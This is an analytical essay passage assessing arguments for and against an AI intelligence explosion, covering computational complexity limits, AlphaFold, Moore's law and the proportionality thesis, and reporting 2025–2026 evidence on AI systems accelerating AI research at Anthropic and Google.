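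Real tasks are rarely worst cases, and people rarely need the perfect answer. Programmers have found provably shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities, although 2^85,900 has more than 25,000 digits. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality, so two agents can face the same growth curve while one is thousands of times faster.

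Small advantages can also bring large rewards. In 2016, the best chess program had a rating of 3,358, against a peak of about 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The Elo formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. Gwern treats this as its chance of winning each game and calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A shipping company that cut the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes would have a major advantage in an industry with profit margins of a few per cent.

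Gwern's reply rebuts the view that complexity will keep machines close to human level, but Walsh expects superhuman machines. He claims more narrowly that complexity can turn exponential growth in computing power into much slower growth in performance. This is true of some problems, and Gwern accepts that the growth curve will "kick in at some point". It would limit an explosion only if designing a better AI is such a problem, which nobody has proved, and a designer needs only a better machine, not the best possible one.

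### Protein folding after AlphaFold

Protein folding, Naam's example of a problem that stays hard, can be tested. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Naam noted that some important versions of the folding problem are exponentially difficult.

In 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold learned from the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out, and it compares each protein chain with related ones from other species instead of simulating the physics. Natural proteins are also far from the worst case, because evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably.

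AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. It is less accurate for proteins that have no fixed shape or switch between several, and for the effects of single mutations. Predicting how a drug will behave in the body, Naam's other example, is a separate problem and is also unsolved. The proofs that folding is hard for arbitrary chains remain valid.

Still, the example now counts against Naam. He had measured the difficulty of one method, simulation, and a different method made most of the practical problem tractable. Someone who uses present methods to estimate how hard it is to design minds could make the same mistake. But the success depended on decades of laboratory work, so it doesn't show that a machine could have solved the problem by thought alone.

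### Two limits revised in late 2026

Some hardness results rest on conjectures, which Gwern had warned might be false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published AI-generated proofs that one of these conjectures, the exponential time hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's models found the core algorithm with no human input.

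The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that researchers had used the exponential time hypothesis to derive many other hardness results, which now lack that support but may still be true. OpenAI's new algorithm offers no improvement for the travelling salesman problem or, in practice, for 3-SAT. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Constant factors can make theoretical breakthroughs, like theoretical barriers, irrelevant in practice.

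Matrix multiplication is an example of a real limit. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n^3 operations. Researchers call the lowest achievable power the exponent. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that Volker Strassen lowered the best known value to about 2.81 in 1969, and that decades of further work brought it to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and human researchers then proved this in other ways. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

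Walsh was right that such limits exist, since no machine, however intelligent, will get the exponent below 9/4. But the best human method had stalled well short of that limit, and AI reached it within months. Ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 cuts the work for a million-by-million matrix about fivefold. Maier expects no change in practical computing, because the exponent describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices.

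## Whether greater intelligence brings a greater ability to improve itself

Rising difficulty and ultimate limits both restrict how much intelligence a given amount of research can produce. An intelligence explosion also requires more intelligence to lead to more research. The philosopher David Chalmers combined these two relationships in a premise he called the proportionality thesis. In Yampolskiy's wording, increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design future AIs. Suppose a machine 10% more intelligent than its makers can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If each successor can do the same, then by induction the machines eventually exceed any given level of intelligence.

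Naam grants that an AI with twice the intelligence does twice the research, but argues that the research yields ever smaller gains in intelligence. In three of his arguments, Walsh denies that a faster or more intelligent machine must be any better at AI research.

### Speed and the fast-thinking dog

Electronic circuits are much faster than neurons, and some proponents of the singularity expect this advantage to make machines more intelligent than humans. Walsh, adapting an idea of Vinge's, replies that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them.

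Yampolskiy answers that nobody has done the experiment. Animals have learned some sign language and basic arithmetic, and people with learning disabilities have mastered very complex behaviour through longer training and different methods. So he thinks a dog with thousands of years of lessons might learn to play decent chess. He suggests that plasticity might make up for any necessary brain structures that dogs lack, since people missing most of their brain can have near-normal abilities. He cites a 2007 case report on a French white-collar worker, but that man had an IQ of 75, and his was a human brain that had adapted to its condition, so the case is weak evidence about dogs.

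Yampolskiy's other, more useful example is the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran fast enough. Extra speed would work here because people already know how to write the program. It would not help the dog play chess, because the dog has no chess program to speed up. Speed therefore helps a mind greatly only if it already has the relevant ability. A machine that does AI research as well as a person, but thinks ten times faster, gets through ten years of a person's thinking in one year.

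If half of a project's time goes on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, thinking ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster, and infinitely fast thinking would only double its pace. Speed gained by buying hardware also doesn't compound. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that extra memory or faster processors improve a system's performance without making it better at improving itself. To get better at that, it would have to engineer a new kind of memory, not just buy more of the old kind.

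The dog argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who expects faster hardware to produce superintelligence on its own. It doesn't affect Good's argument, which starts from a machine that is already better than people at designing machines.

### Human intelligence as a threshold

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that human-level AI would lead quickly to greater-than-human AI, and that the period of rough equality would probably be brief. Walsh asks why anything special should happen at the human level. Intelligence runs along a spectrum from cockroach through mouse to human, and people differ in intelligence, so it isn't clear whether a machine must surpass the average person or the smartest who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that humans are less special than we thought, and Walsh expects AI to show the same about our intelligence. He allows that some level of intelligence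 might be a tipping point.

Defenders of the threshold can agree with all of this. They take the relevant level to be the ability to do AI research, and think human intelligence matters only because people are the only creatures known to have that ability. Walsh objects that this assumes its conclusion by taking for granted that people are intelligent enough to design the machine that starts the chain. He adds that even if people can build a superhuman machine, it may not be intelligent enough to set off a singularity.

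The first half of this objection is hard to reconcile with his own prediction that people will build superhuman AI. The second half is stronger, because a machine that is slightly better at research than its makers could sustain progress at slightly above the human pace, which would not be an intelligence explosion.

Naam also points out that tens or hundreds of thousands of people contribute to an advanced AI, counting those who develop its chips and the materials in them, and that the first machine to surpass one person won't come close to equalling them all. This raises the threshold for self-improvement, but a company could still reach it by running many copies of the machine.

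Yampolskiy doubted in 2015 that human-level ability would be enough for a machine to improve itself. He wrote that people carry their own source code in their DNA and have never worked out how it produces their intelligence. But AI developers regularly train better models without understanding how the models work, and a machine could do the same.

In his reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy gives the Church–Turing thesis as another reason to treat the human level as special. In his version, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute a function of whole numbers if and only if it can be computed by a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. He concludes that human-level intelligence is equivalent to a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program.

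If the thesis is true, a patient enough person with a pencil could compute anything that an ordinary computer can. But the thesis doesn't address how long the computation takes or how anyone finds the right program, which are what matter in research. Given unlimited memory, a home computer from 1980 is also universal, but it can't do AI research. Machines became universal decades ago without an intelligence explosion, so universality can't be the tipping point that Bostrom had in mind.

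### Skill at a task and skill at improving

Walsh considers the "meta-intelligence" argument one of his strongest. He says the idea of a singularity confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. Chalmers writes that if people produce human-level AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and so reach "AI+", a system more intelligent than any human. Walsh questions whether this is likely. He says progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially rapid nor easy, and the algorithms often reach a level on a task beyond which no amount of tuning helps.

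Walsh offers two pieces of evidence. The first is deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which had recently transformed speech and image recognition. According to Walsh, the gains came largely from more data and bigger networks, and people had to work hard for any improvement in the algorithms. A network that got better at recognising speech did not improve deep learning itself. The second is human learning. People find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. IQ scores have risen over the past century, a trend called the Flynn effect, but only slowly, and Walsh writes that raising your own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago.

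Neither comparison is close. Speech recognition is not AI research, so nobody should expect skill at one to help with the other. A system that writes and tests software would be a closer comparison, because much of AI research consists of writing and testing software. The IQ comparison is weak because people can't edit or copy their brains, or try out a thousand variants of them overnight. Yampolskiy lists the ease of copying and editing software among the advantages that an AI might have over us. Good's chain also requires only that a mind build a better one, not that it raise its own intelligence. AI researchers build better AI systems without becoming any cleverer themselves.

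Yampolskiy replies directly that a superintelligence by definition outperforms people in every domain, including AI research, so it will improve on itself if improvement is possible. He grants that this possibility "remains a speculation", and calls the objection "probably the strongest" of Walsh's six. But the definition, like Good's premises, implies only that the machine is better than people at AI research, not that it is better by enough to improve on itself.

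Walsh's argument shows that machines' other abilities are poor evidence that they can improve machines, and that the proportionality thesis needs evidence of its own. It doesn't show that machines will be unable to improve machines.

### Intel and Moore's law

Naam's example of Intel offers some evidence that greater intelligence does not bring a proportionate gain in design ability. If it did, the company's better processors should have made each doubling of transistor density come sooner than the last, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant.

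The time needed to double the density of transistors stayed constant only because the industry kept adding researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated research effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They found that doubling the density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. At first sight this strengthens Naam's case, because better tools didn't shorten the doubling time even with a growing workforce.

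However, an 18-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings, and over the same four decades or so the industry doubled transistor density about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore gave roughly five doublings of density, far above the value of one at which a closed loop starts to accelerate. By this measure, difficulty rose too slowly to prevent an explosion. But the industry lacked a strong link from better chips back to better research, because Intel's human designers did not get smarter or faster when the chips did.

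On the table's figures, each doubling takes about 14% more work than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes two years.

| Who designs the chips | Years for each of the first five doublings | Total time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 2, 2.29, 2.62, 2.99, 3.42 | infinite |
| A growing number of people (roughly what happened) | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | infinite |
| A fixed number of AIs that think twice as fast after each doubling | 2, 1.14, 0.65, 0.37, 0.21 | 4.7 years |

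The last row shouldn't be read as a forecast, because factories take years to build, doubling a chip's transistors doesn't make a machine think twice as fast, and the shrinking times would soon reach the minimum generation time that Ord describes. But the row does show that the Intel example can't count against loops in which machines do the research themselves. The example counts against loops in which people still do most of the thinking, as they did in AI research in 2016 but do less and less today.

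### AI systems that work on AI

Walsh wrote in 2016 that deep learning algorithms "have not improved themselves". This was true at the time, but it stopped being true within a decade. In May 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important operation in training its Gemini language models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a model had helped to speed up the training of its successors, though a saving of 1% is far too small to set off a chain reaction of self-improvement.

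That October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the state of the field as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" (quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*). He added that this was not yet self-improving AI.

AlphaEvolve needs an automatic test that can score every attempt. Much research has no such test, because somebody must first decide which question to ask and what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on this kind of work. They gave the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments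 and full web access. The human authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they tested the ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the approach. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance across dozens of rounds of revision. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent.

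The test covers only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are probably not a quirk of one model. But both companies have since released stronger models. The result fits Walsh's distinction fairly well, since the agents could carry out research tasks but couldn't tell whether the research was making progress. It is harder to say whether this gap will last or the next models will learn this skill too.

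### Work done by AI and the pace of progress

AI can do a large share of the work in a laboratory without speeding up progress. It may take over the easy parts while the work left to people still limits the pace, or it may only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as adding researchers did in chip development.

The share of work done by AI has risen very quickly. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports figures from Anthropic, where AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

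The best evidence on the pace of AI improvement comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

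Much of the public case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, and that ruling this out requires including the unreleased models.

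METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

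A doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. Capability depends on both the quality of the algorithms and the amount of computation used in training. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
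2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress goes up with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times faster. If both the estimate and these self-reports are roughly right, AI has multiplied research labour about ten times but progress only about twice. This large gap does not rule out an explosion, which depends on whether the next improvement in AI again multiplies research labour by enough.

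The self-reports allow only a crude test, because people are poor judges of their own speed-up. Anthropic engineers had earlier reported a fourfold gain with Claude Opus 4.8, so a twelvefold gain would mean that productivity has since tripled. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that self-sustaining acceleration requires productivity to rise by 15% per point on the capabilities index, which compounds to roughly a tripling over eight points. If the newer internal models score less than eight points above Opus 4.8, the reported gain per point exceeds that threshold.

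Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work. AI agents wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to review every change, according to a passage quoted in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026). The article also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that researchers and models were now building the next version together.

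On November 29, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. AI now helps design new models, tune their settings, generate their training data and find their bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

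The two statements can both be true. AI might be keeping progress at Google from slowing without speeding it up. Progress might also have sped up after the October report. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to November 18, but these were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their number doesn't measure how fast capability is growing.
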